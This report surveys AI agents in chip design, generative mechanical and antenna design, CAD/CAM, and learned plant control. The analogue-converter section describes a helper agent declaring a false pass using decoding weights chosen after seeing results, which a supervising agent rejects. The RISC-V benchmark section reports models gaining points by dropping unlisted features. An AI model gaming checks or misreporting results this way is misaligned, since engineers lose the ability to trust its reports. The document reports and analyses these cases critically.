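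The Verkor team forecasts that groups of about 100 engineers will be able to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. That is a large extrapolation from such a small processor. The team also used the agent to fix functional and timing faults in a larger, 13-stage processor, but published no measurements of that work.

Older software can supply some of the missing expertise. High-level synthesis tools turn a program in a language such as C++ into RTL, and they have many standard hardware structures built in. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 11 tasks on reprogrammable chips. The agents' designs ran 2.3 times as fast on average when made through high-level synthesis as when written directly in RTL, and 2.6 times as fast when the agents also refined the generated RTL.

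The synthesis tool brought the largest gain on a task that removes overlapping boxes from the output of an object detector. An agent gave the tool two short instructions, and the resulting hardware handled 256 boxes at once. When the same agent wrote the RTL itself, it built 32 parallel lanes for one step and 8 for the other, and the circuit needed 1.86 million cycles instead of 127,000. But the faster circuit used about 22 times as many logic elements. On two small tasks, one of the agents did better without the tool.

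### Agents on production chips

The best-documented commercial use is at OpenAI, which unveiled its first custom chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in June 2026. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs trained AI models rather than training new ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), engineers remained in charge of the project, and their team averaged fewer than 100 people. They asked models to analyse, change or write parts of the design, then checked the results. Much of this code was in XLS, an open-source high-level synthesis tool from Google. Broadcom did most of the physical design and handled manufacturing.

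OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. The savings came from many small arithmetic circuits. One redesigned multiplier, for instance, used about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The new circuits work in the manufactured chips. The percentages apply only to those two units, not to the whole chip. If the vector unit took up a tenth of the chip, a 13% saving there would shrink the whole chip by 1.3%.

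An OpenAI model rewrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) code for blocks of a flagship graphics processor (GPU) from the chipmaker AMD, which engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area, but does not explain how it combines the three into one number. It describes the improvement as about a year of normal progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship central processor.

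AI agents are better suited to rewriting a finished block than to designing a new one. The old RTL defines exactly what the block must do, so the agent can use a conventional tool to check that its version behaves the same. For its new design, Design Conductor had only a page of requirements and whatever tests it could build from them.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware for *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the Jalapeño team also used the standard EDA programs for timing and signal checks before tape-out, and that there is "no real alternative today".

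### Faster processors with parts missing

To compare its models with one another, OpenAI tested them on two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task a model received the existing RTL and had to make the processor faster. In the other it received written requirements and designed a processor from scratch. A design that failed a correctness check in simulation scored zero. For the others, the score was proportional to

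throughput = instructions per cycle × cycles per second.

This formula penalises the common mistake of raising the instructions per cycle while slowing the clock too much. If a change raises the instructions per cycle from 0.5 to 0.6 but slows the clock from 100 to 80 MHz, throughput falls from 50 to 48 million instructions a second.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the five models, had the highest average score on both processors when it improved existing code. Surprisingly, all five models scored higher when they started from scratch. OpenAI suspects that part of this advantage came from omitting some of the original processors' features, namely performance counters, which help engineers find out why a program is slow, and some additional instructions. The requirements did not include these features and they added little speed on the test programs, so a new design could omit them without losing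 points. However, software that used one of the missing instructions would not run on the faster processor.

The test also allowed designs up to 16 times the area of the original, and it estimated clock rates before physical layout. OpenAI recommends requiring the omitted features, tightening the area limit and measuring timing on the finished layout. The cycles-per-instruction limit in Verkor's document served the same purpose, because in both cases the agent improved what people had chosen to measure.

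### Where full flows break down

Agents do less well when they have to use factory-grade tools to take a design from RTL to layout. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents take PicoRV32 through commercial EDA software at two clock targets, using three agent designs and four language models. Many of the failures in physical design had little to do with circuits and came from commands that were wrong for the tool's installed version or current mode. Written guidance on EDA improved the agents' grasp of individual steps but did not ensure that they finished the whole flow.

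Agents that got about equally far in designing a chip differed in cost efficiency, a measure that relates the quality of the design to running time and cost, by a factor of up to 141. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a finished layout about whether an agent is worth using.

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical-design tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work with real tools. The Verkor and Hsu processor projects may have gone so smoothly partly because their tools were easier to use. Both used OpenROAD's open-source flow, which comes with ready-made scripts for every stage, and Hsu's agent started from an existing configuration for a similar processor. If so, better tool interfaces could help as much as better models. *Special Research Session* (2026), a paper for the Design Automation Conference, observes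 that software agents became reliable partly because researchers built environments where the agents could run and test their work.

### Analogue circuits and false passes

Digital circuits tolerate small disturbances because a signal only has to count as 0 or 1. In an analogue circuit the exact voltage matters, and a slightly longer wire can spoil the result. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, tested agents on an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. The converter had to deliver 11 bits 5.12 million times a second, with a ratio of signal to noise and distortion (SNDR) of at least 60 decibels. An SNDR of *S* decibels corresponds to

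effective bits = (*S* − 1.76) / 6.02,

so the minimum of 60 is worth about 9.7 bits.

Each design agent worked in isolation. A separate supervising agent recalculated the key figures from raw data, and a stronger helper agent could step in when a design agent got stuck. One design agent had only the specification. Another was also told to build and test simple models of every block first. A third received the specification and a description of a human design for a different manufacturing process, with all confidential data removed.

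| | With a human reference design | Specification only | Specification and models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final SNDR after layout (dB) | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Area (square micrometres) | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
| Hours to sign-off | 18.9 | Not reached | 26.8 |
| Extra help | None | Four pieces of human advice, helper agent | Helper agent |

All three agents met the specification on paper but fell 8 to 13 decibels short of their paper designs in the first full simulation of the layout. Finding the causes took most of the time. The agent with the reference design removed one kind of stray electrical effect at a time and found that some capacitors had longer wires than others, which distorted the weight of each bit. It rearranged the capacitors in rings, predicted 63.9 decibels for the new layout and got 63.6.

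The same run produced a serious false pass. The agent first reported 66.99 decibels after layout, or 10.8 effective bits, because one of its tools mishandled the capacitance between neighbouring wires. The correct figure was 57.67 decibels, or 9.3 bits, which fails the specification. Elsewhere, a logic block with missing connections passed the check of layout against schematic. Close to the deadline, the helper agent declared a pass using output-decoding weights it had chosen after seeing the results. The supervising agent rejected the claim because a real chip could not obtain those weights without calibration.

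Yoshioka concludes that agents can already take over schematic design and the porting of existing circuits, but are poor at verifying their own work and at knowing when to stop. The human in the experiment wrote the specification and the acceptance criteria, and set deadlines because the agents kept optimising after they had met the targets. Before layout began, the human also told every agent how to arrange the capacitors and which wires needed low resistance. When the agent with only the specification could not get a switch to work, the human suggested which tests to run. These converters exist only in simulation, and the simulations left out noise and random manufacturing differences between components.

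Confidentiality is another obstacle, because factories forbid customers from sending process data to outside AI services. Yoshioka therefore also tested two openly available models on university servers with a commercial process kit. Kimi K3 completed five of six tasks, and MiniMax M3 completed two. Neither could repair a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms.

### What the EDA companies sell

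The three largest EDA vendors all now offer agents. The descriptions below are the companies' own, collected by Liu and colleagues and in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

| Company | Product | What the company says it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | AgentEngineer, on the Autopilot platform | Seven agents for verification, layout, analogue design and other engineering work | Planned for late 2026 |
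| Synopsys and OpenAI | GPT-Synopsys | A model trained to operate Synopsys tools like an expert | In development, no release date |
| Cadence | ChipStack AI Super Agent | Writes, tests and repairs RTL | Launched February 2026 |
| Siemens | Fuse EDA AI Agent, Questa One Agentic Toolkit | Coordinates tools from RTL to manufacturing checks | Announced |

Cadence makes the boldest claims. According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026), the company says an extended version of ChipStack will speed up RTL testing at Nvidia more than 40 times, cutting a typical five-week round to less than a day. This is a forecast, as the product is due to reach its first customers in the second half of 2026. Nvidia also supplies the AI models inside it. Cadence calls this version "Level 5", meaning full autonomy, but level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale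 still requires a person's approval.

An engineer using GPT-Synopsys would set goals for timing or power and review the finished work. GPT-Synopsys would run Synopsys's existing programs, which would still do the calculations and checks. The model will run on OpenAI's servers. The companies promise to encrypt customers' designs and not to train models on them, but as Tom's Hardware points out, they have not published a price or said who will own the designs the model produces.

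### Does the loop feed on itself?

If AI helps to design better AI chips, and those chips make better AI possible, progress might accelerate without further human effort. OpenAI (2026) made a version of this argument when it unveiled Jalapeño, describing a "flywheel" in which efficient chips allow better models, better models lead to better products, and revenue from those products pays for the next generation of chips.

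Some parts of this loop have clearly become faster. Jalapeño went from its first RTL to tape-out in nine months, while Ho says the norm used to be 18 months to two years. Programming the finished chip went faster still. According to Infobae, when the first units arrived from the factory in May 2026, one important routine ran at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit, and after about 40 hours of work with OpenAI's models it ran at 88.94%. The original code was almost unoptimised, so human experts' code is a fairer comparison. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written versions of selected routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. These are software improvements, so every installed chip can use them without being remanufactured.

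Other parts of the process have hardly changed. The whole project took just under 20 months from first architecture to first chip, including up to 11 months for planning before the RTL and manufacturing after it. Cutting the stage between them from 18 months to nine, with the rest unchanged, makes a project only 1.45 times as fast (29/20). Even if AI eliminated the remaining nine months, the next project would be at most about 1.8 times as fast as this one (20/11). AI may shorten the planning as well, but manufacturing would still take months.

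Three months after the first chips arrived, OpenAI was still testing whether Jalapeño was ready for production, with installation due to begin by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version does up to 25% more work per watt, so the first version left room for improvement, but a revision requires another round of manufacturing.

It is also hard to tell how much of Jalapeño's advantage comes from AI. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as on comparable Nvidia systems at peak throughput, and attributes this gain to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models. The area savings in two units are small by comparison. The schedule was short partly because the engineers avoided difficult new technologies, such as stacking chips in three dimensions.

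Savings in area also get used up. Once a model has made an adder 15% smaller, the next model starts from the smaller adder and has less left to remove. Suppose a first improvement of size *g* leads, through better AI, to a second one of size *kg*, then to a third of *k*²*g*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *k*).

If each round's gain is 0.3 times the one before (*k* = 0.3), a first gain of 10% grows to a total of about 14% and then levels off. The loop sustains itself only if *k* is 1 or more. OpenAI has not published an estimate of *k*, and it cannot be calculated from the gains on Jalapeño and the AMD chips because those are first-round gains.

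Jalapeño can contribute to better models only indirectly. It is not designed to train them, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, as Axios notes in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño can free other chips for training and run the agents that work on its successors. Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat the nine-month schedule back to back, because the underlying technology will not be ready each time, and a chip only 2% better would not justify replacing the ones already installed.

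## How software designs mechanical parts and antennas

Engineers have to design the shape of a mechanical part or an antenna, whereas chip-layout software arranges cells whose shapes the factory has already fixed. Engineers usually start from a familiar form, such as an I-beam or a straight rod, and adjust its dimensions. Software can also search among shapes that nobody has drawn. The engineer states what the part must do and how to score it, and the program changes the shape until the score stops improving.

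### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation works out where a block of material should be solid and where it should be empty. The engineer specifies the block, its supports, the loads on it and the amount of material the part may use. The program divides the block into small cells, gives each cell a density *ρ* between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and looks for the densities that make the part stiffest. It scores each design by its compliance, which *Robust and stochastic compliance-based topology optimization with finitely many loading scenarios* (2021) defines as

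*C* = **u**ᵀ**Ku** = **f**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**f**.

Here **f** lists the forces on the part, **u** lists how far each point moves, and **K** is the stiffness matrix that relates the two. For a single force, the compliance *C* is the force multiplied by the distance the part moves under it, so a lower value means a stiffer part. The program minimises *C* while keeping the amount of material fixed.

A density of 0.4 means little in a part made of solid steel. The program therefore discourages intermediate densities by multiplying the stiffness of solid material by *ρ*ᵖ, where *p* is usually 3, as in *Two-level Continuous Topology Optimization in Structural Mechanics* (2023). A cell of density 0.5 then uses half the material of a solid cell but provides only an eighth of its stiffness. *A 55-line code for large-scale parallel topology optimization in 2D and 3D* (2020) traces this penalty to Bendsøe, to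 Zhou and Rozvany, and to Mlejnek.

A block of four cells, arranged in two columns of two, shows the effect. A plate that can only move straight down presses on both columns with a force of 1. A solid cell has a stiffness of 1, and there is enough material for two solid cells. A column of two equal cells is half as stiff as one of its cells, and the stiffnesses of the two columns add. If every cell has density 0.5, the penalty reduces each cell's stiffness to 0.125, so the block's stiffness is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 and its compliance is 1/0.125 = 8.

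| Arrangement | Left column | Right column | Compliance without penalty | Compliance with *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| More on the left | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Left column solid | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No support | No support |

Without the penalty, the first three arrangements are equally stiff, so the program has no basis for choosing solid metal. Adding the penalty makes the solid column four times as stiff as the even spread.

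To find such a design, the program calculates each cell's sensitivity, which is how much compliance would change if the cell got slightly more material. In the second row of the table, extra material on the left helps 2.25 times as much as on the right (0.6²/0.4²). The program therefore moves material to the left, which increases the advantage further, until the right column is empty. The design of a real part usually starts with the same density everywhere, as *eCNNTO* (2026) describes, and the loads and supports create the first differences. Like a placement program that accepts only improvements, the search can miss a much better design. A final step makes any cells with intermediate densities solid or empty, according to *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026).

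Some designs score well only because the simulation is wrong. One example is a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty cells. Simple simulations overestimate the stiffness of cells that touch only at their corners, so a checkerboard can look strong when a real one would fall apart. Averaging each cell's density with those of its neighbours prevents the pattern.

The engineer's description of the problem can also be wrong. In the four-cell block, the right side is empty because the plate cannot tilt. If the plate in the real machine can tilt, there is no material under a load on its right edge. Engineers can reduce this risk by optimising a part for many possible loads at once.

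### A circuit that evolved on a chip

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each design, whereas topology optimisation needs a formula for the effect of each small change. The evolutionary algorithm creates a population of random designs, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and slightly altering the better ones.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has logic cells that software can rewire. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a 10-by-10 corner of these cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no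 clock or outside components to time the tones, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to measure.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the better strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

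Thompson had to design the score carefully. An earlier version that registered only whether the output was high or low failed. With the voltage score, useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output gained a few points from quirks of the measurement, and the population would not have evolved past them. Thompson adjusted two constants so that these circuits scored zero.

By about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible faults. Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours, but did not establish which.

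The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output flickered when the chip was hotter, at 43 °C, or cooler, at 23.5 °C. Its score also fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, although 100 more generations of evolution restored it. He could say which cells mattered and how the output depended on frequency and temperature, but not how the circuit measured time.

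### A bent wire in orbit

In the early 2000s NASA used evolutionary algorithms to design a radio antenna for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Hornby, Lohn and Linden describe two algorithms, one that evolved a branching set of construction instructions and another that evolved a list of numbers specifying the antenna's shape. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the mission antenna contractor's hand-designed one.

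A change in the satellites' orbit then altered the antenna's requirements. The engineers kept the algorithms and changed mainly the scoring. Within a month they had designed, built and tested two new antennas, according to Tech Briefs, and one of them flew. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, as NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records, and carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

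Engineers could test an evolved antenna as a whole, even though there may be no reason for any single bend in it. They could simulate it using equations, known since the nineteenth century, that link a conductor's shape to its radio waves. They could then measure how strongly the antenna transmitted in each direction and put it through the same flight tests as any other antenna.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

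Chips for phones, car radar and satellite links contain metal structures that filter, split and transmit radio signals. Designers usually pick a known template and tune its dimensions, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead works backwards from the electrical behaviour it wants, which is called inverse design. The program in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, divides a surface into small cells and can combine them into almost any shape.

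A grid of 20 by 20 cells, each with or without metal, allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, and an accurate electromagnetic simulation of even one takes time. The group therefore trained a neural network to predict a structure's behaviour from its shape. A search program can then use the network to test many shapes and keep the promising ones.

The network predicts scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others and how much bounces back. A good two-way splitter, for example, sends half the power to each output and reflects almost none.

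The group had some of its designs manufactured in a 90-nanometre process, according to MathWorks. Sengupta thought the layout of one amplifier looked like a QR code. He says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, though this is the inventor's own comparison. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he told The Engineer. Engineers can still measure a finished chip's scattering parameters at every frequency it will use. These measurements also reveal any shapes for which the neural network's prediction was wrong.

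Other groups have measured similar devices. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes power amplifiers from the University of Southern California that convert more than 30% of the power they draw into high-frequency radio signals. At the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, researchers used inverse design to make parts that steer light on a chip. They gave the program manufacturing limits in advance, such as how sharply a structure could curve. The resulting mirrors are about 11 micrometres long and reflect up to 98.5% of the light, according to Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*.

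### Rocket engines from written rules

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, generates rocket engines with a program named Noyron. People have written physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits into the program, which calculates a complete shape from a specification, according to TCT Magazine. In principle, an engineer can therefore trace the width of a cooling channel back to the rule that set it. Noyron differs greatly from an evolutionary algorithm or a neural network, although headlines call its engines AI-designed.

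The first engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), from Airborne Engineering, the British company that owns the test stand, confirms a long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust. LEAP 71 later fired two 20-kilonewton methane engines, one with a conventional bell nozzle and the other an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the engines went from specification to ignition in under three weeks.

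The tests also showed where the rules needed work. The engines did not start and stop smoothly enough, especially the aerospike, so the company decided to add a better ignition system. A few firings in one week show little about how an engine ages over dozens of flights. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced a Noyron-designed aerospike ten times as powerful, which had not yet been fired.

### Testing a design that nobody can explain

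Engineers can test a bracket without understanding its shape, just as they can check a chip layout. They know how metal parts fail, such as by bending, buckling, or cracking under repeated loads, so they can apply loads greater than those expected in use and measure the result. They can also test the NASA antenna and the Princeton chips without understanding their designs, because a few measurable quantities describe what each has to do.

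Thompson's circuit was harder to test because it relied on effects that digital designers suppress. Designers normally divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another, mainly to make the circuit understandable. The restrictions also make it insensitive to things like electrical noise from a neighbouring cell. The evolutionary algorithm had no such restrictions. It used whatever raised the score in that corner of that chip at that temperature, and the score did not depend on whether the circuit worked elsewhere or at other temperatures.

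Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He accepted that no test could cover every combination. Ten conditions with a high and a low setting each give 1,024 combinations, and testing a circuit for five seconds in each would take 85 minutes. More seriously, a test varies only the conditions somebody has thought of. If a digital circuit keeps to the usual restrictions, software can instead prove some of its properties for every possible input.

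It is therefore reasonable to use a part that no one can explain when engineers know which conditions affect it and can test it beyond the range they expect in use. If they don't know which conditions matter, a perfect test result may depend on something as ordinary as the temperature of the laboratory.

### AI models that draw parts

Before a shop can machine a part, it needs a computer-aided design (CAD) model that describes every face and edge exactly. The model must be a valid solid, with a closed surface that does not cut through itself. Language models can now write programs that build these CAD models. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice.

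| Task | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of part | 12 | 12 correct |
| Find features such as holes and slots | 6 | 3 fully correct |
| Build models from engineering drawings | 8 | 6 with every part valid; 1 of 3 multi-part designs fitted together |
| Build models from text | 12 | 12 met the listed requirements; 11 valid |
| Rebuild a shape as an editable model | 11 | 6 valid; 4 of these also passed all ten changes of dimension |

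The last task tests whether a model is useful for further design work. In an editable model, the dimensions depend on one another, so a hole through a wall should still go through if the wall becomes thicker. One model of a housing looked correct, but when the researchers made the housing deeper, the new material closed its holes because their depth was not linked to that of the housing.

Some of the models built from text met every listed requirement but had gaps between parts that should join, or drive components that weren't connected to what they were supposed to move. GPT-6 Astra checked and revised its own work, but its revisions sometimes made the errors larger. The longest case took 3 hours and 41 minutes.

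Error rates are much lower on simple parts. *CAD-WAM* (2026) compared ten systems on up to 7,962 parts with detailed text descriptions. The parts needed only about two steps each on average, and every step either extends a flat outline into a solid shape or cuts such a shape away. GPT-6 Astra produced invalid models for only two parts, or 0.025%. The rate was 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 28–29% for two smaller general models. A small model trained for the task had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra, at 0.67%, but matched the intended shapes more closely.

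In *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), older models produced invalid results about 15% of the time on the easiest level and 70–90% of the time on the hardest. A program that runs can still produce the wrong shape. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with extra rounds of computation, wrote valid code for every drawing in four test sets, but it measures shape accuracy separately.

### From the model to the machine tool

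Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns the CAD model into G-code, a list of movements with their coordinates and speeds. The machine tool's controller then drives the motors to carry out these movements. GPT-4-generation language models could write correct G-code only for simple operations such as drilling, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025).

*MillBill* (2026) presents an agent that handles the whole chain and leaves the geometry to conventional software. A neural network first identifies holes, pockets and other features. The software then chooses from which of six sides to approach the block. A cutter must be able to reach a surface as well as have a clear line to it, because the holder that grips the cutter is wider than the cutter itself. The software therefore requires

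*H* − *z* ≤ *L*,

where *z* is the height of the point to be cut, *H* is the highest part of the workpiece under the holder, and *L* is the cutter's usable length. The floor of a narrow pocket 60 millimetres deep is out of reach for a cutter with 50 usable millimetres, even though it is visible from above.

Next, a language model revises a standard plan of operations, cutters and speeds. Conventional software calculates the tool path, generates the G-code, simulates the cutting and compares the result with the design. If parts of the surface are wrong, the agent can change the plan and try again, up to three builds in all.

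The researchers compared MillBill with language models that wrote their own geometry code and G-code for the same 100 parts. The table gives the average share of each part's surface that was within 0.1 millimetres of the design, and the share where the tool cut too deep.

| System | Within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill, without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
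| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% |

Qwen's own programs produced parts that matched the target surface less closely than the uncut blocks, which already matched 10.6% of it. Qwen's score covers only the 82 parts for which it produced a usable result. The best system used the same model inside MillBill, but the model added only 0.4 percentage points, and most of the result came from the conventional software.

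MillBill's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than it looks. MillBill could correct its mistakes, while GPT-6 Astra had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. With a single build, MillBill reached 95.6%. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, 90.2% against 89.3%. The models that wrote their own code made most of their errors when the part had to be turned on its side or when they had to allow for the size of the tool.

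The 97.4% score is a share of the surface and does not show how many parts are usable. Extra metal can come off in another pass, but one cut that goes too deep in a bearing seat can ruin the part. The simulation also leaves out screw threads, the clamps that hold the block, and any bending, vibration or wear of the cutter. A machinist would still have to work out how to clamp the part, check that the tool holder clears it, and measure the first piece cut in metal.

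## How computers keep a plant running

A chemical plant runs day and night, so its controllers have to correct errors while the product is flowing. They work in layers, and each layer sets targets for the one below. One example of this layering is the control of a tank that feeds a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points.

### Holding a tank at the right level

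Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and should stay filled to 200 centimetres. The column draws 10 litres a second, and a half-open inlet valve lets in the same amount. A sensor measures the level and a controller moves the valve.

A controller that reacts only to the present error might open the valve by 2 percentage points for every centimetre the level is too low. If the column starts drawing 12 litres a second, the valve has to open from 50% to 60% to keep up. But this controller adds those 10 points only while the level is 5 centimetres low, so the level stays there.

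Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control solves this by adding two terms:

*u* = *u*₀ + *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the valve opening, *u*₀ is its usual value of 50%, and *e* is the error, the number of centimetres by which the level is too low. The integral adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The derivative responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

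Let *K*₁ = 2, *K*₂ = 0.2 and *K*₃ = 1, with time in minutes. Some minutes after the change, the level is 4 centimetres low, the accumulated error is 15 centimetre-minutes, and the gap is closing by 0.4 centimetres a minute. The controller then sets the valve to 50 + 8 + 3 − 0.4 = 60.6%, slightly more than the column needs, so the level keeps rising. Once the level is back at 200, the integral term alone supplies the extra 10 points.

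Nicolas Minorsky proposed PID control in 1922, according to Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems. The company says a PID controller works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, such as changes in both the weather and the raw material, or when targets change often. Operators then have to take over.

### From one loop to a whole plant

A PLC can handle the on-off decisions around the tank, such as when to run the pump. It reads all its sensors into memory, runs its program once, sets all its outputs, and begins again. Engineers write the program, lately with help from AI models. The program might include an interlock, a rule that blocks an action unless a condition is met. For example, an interlock could keep the pump off when the tank is nearly empty.

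A cycle often takes about 10 milliseconds. If a sensor's value changes just after the PLC has read it, the program will not use the new value until the next cycle, so the response can take almost 20 milliseconds. In that time the tank's level falls by at most a hundredth of a centimetre, but a conveyor belt running at 2 metres a second moves almost 4 centimetres.

A DCS connects hundreds or thousands of feedback loops, and one loop can set the target for another. For example, the tank's level controller can set a target for a flow controller, which moves the valve. If the pressure in the supply pipe jumps, the flow controller corrects the valve within seconds, before the level has changed much.

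Operators can usually choose a mode for each loop. In manual mode, they set the valve themselves. In automatic mode, they set the target and the controller moves the valve. In cascade mode, another program sets the target. An operator who distrusts that program can therefore disconnect it and leave the ordinary loop running.

### Planning ahead

Suppose the column will draw 16 litres a second for four minutes, starting five minutes from now. The supply pipe can deliver only 13, and the tank level must not fall below 180 centimetres. During those four minutes the tank loses 3 litres a second, which lowers the level by 9 centimetres a minute. If the level starts at 200, a PID controller can only open the valve fully, and the level still falls to 164.

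Model predictive control avoids this by filling the tank in advance. The controller uses a mathematical model of the tank to predict the level over the next *N* steps, called the horizon. It then looks for the series of valve settings that minimises a cost such as

*J* = Σ(*yₖ* − *r*)² + *λ*Σ(Δ*uₖ*)²,

while keeping the valve and the level within their limits. Here *yₖ* is the predicted level at step *k*, *r* is the target, and Δ*uₖ* is the change in the valve's position. A larger *λ* makes for gentler valve movements. In the example, the controller has to raise the level to at least 216 centimetres before the heavy demand begins, which takes about two minutes of maximum inflow.

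The controller carries out only the first step of its plan. It then measures the level again, moves the horizon forward and calculates a new plan, so an error in the model has little time to grow. In most plants it sends targets to the PID loops instead of moving valves directly. Engineers choose the model, the limits and *λ*.

This layer, which the industry calls advanced process control, depends on its model. Yokogawa says it responds poorly to rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes in the equipment. A distillation column in changeable weather can have several of these problems at once.

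### Learning a control rule

A learned controller does most of its calculation before it reaches the plant. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, the method Google used to place chip components. At each step the controller receives the state of a simulated plant, such as its levels, temperatures and flows. It chooses an action, such as two valve positions, and receives a reward. Training adjusts the rule that links states to actions so as to maximise the expected value of

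*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *γ* is slightly below 1. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The controller may therefore accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

Engineers have to express what they want from the plant as a reward. For a column that needs a steady level and little steam, they might choose

reward = −(*d*/5)² − 0.5*s*,

where *d* is the deviation from the target level in percent and *s* is the steam used in tonnes an hour. A perfectly steady level with 3 tonnes of steam scores −1.5. A deviation of 2% with 2 tonnes scores −1.16, which is better, and a deviation of 5% with 1.8 tonnes scores −1.9. If the engineers weighted steam ten times as heavily, the 5% deviation would win. Nothing in the training would reveal that they had chosen the wrong weight.

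Training a controller in a simulator prevents its early errors from damaging anything, but the controller can also learn behavior that fails in the real plant. Engineers therefore limit what it can do after training. If its output would open a valve to 85% and the limit is 70%, the control system sends 70%.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials has run a learned controller for more than four years at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Most of the process was already automatic, but at one column operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and to use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the job with the distributed control system (DCS) and advanced process control.

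Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning method for such problems in 2018. They tried it on a set of three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant before the Yokkaichi project began in August 2020. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the team then moved from simulation to direct control.

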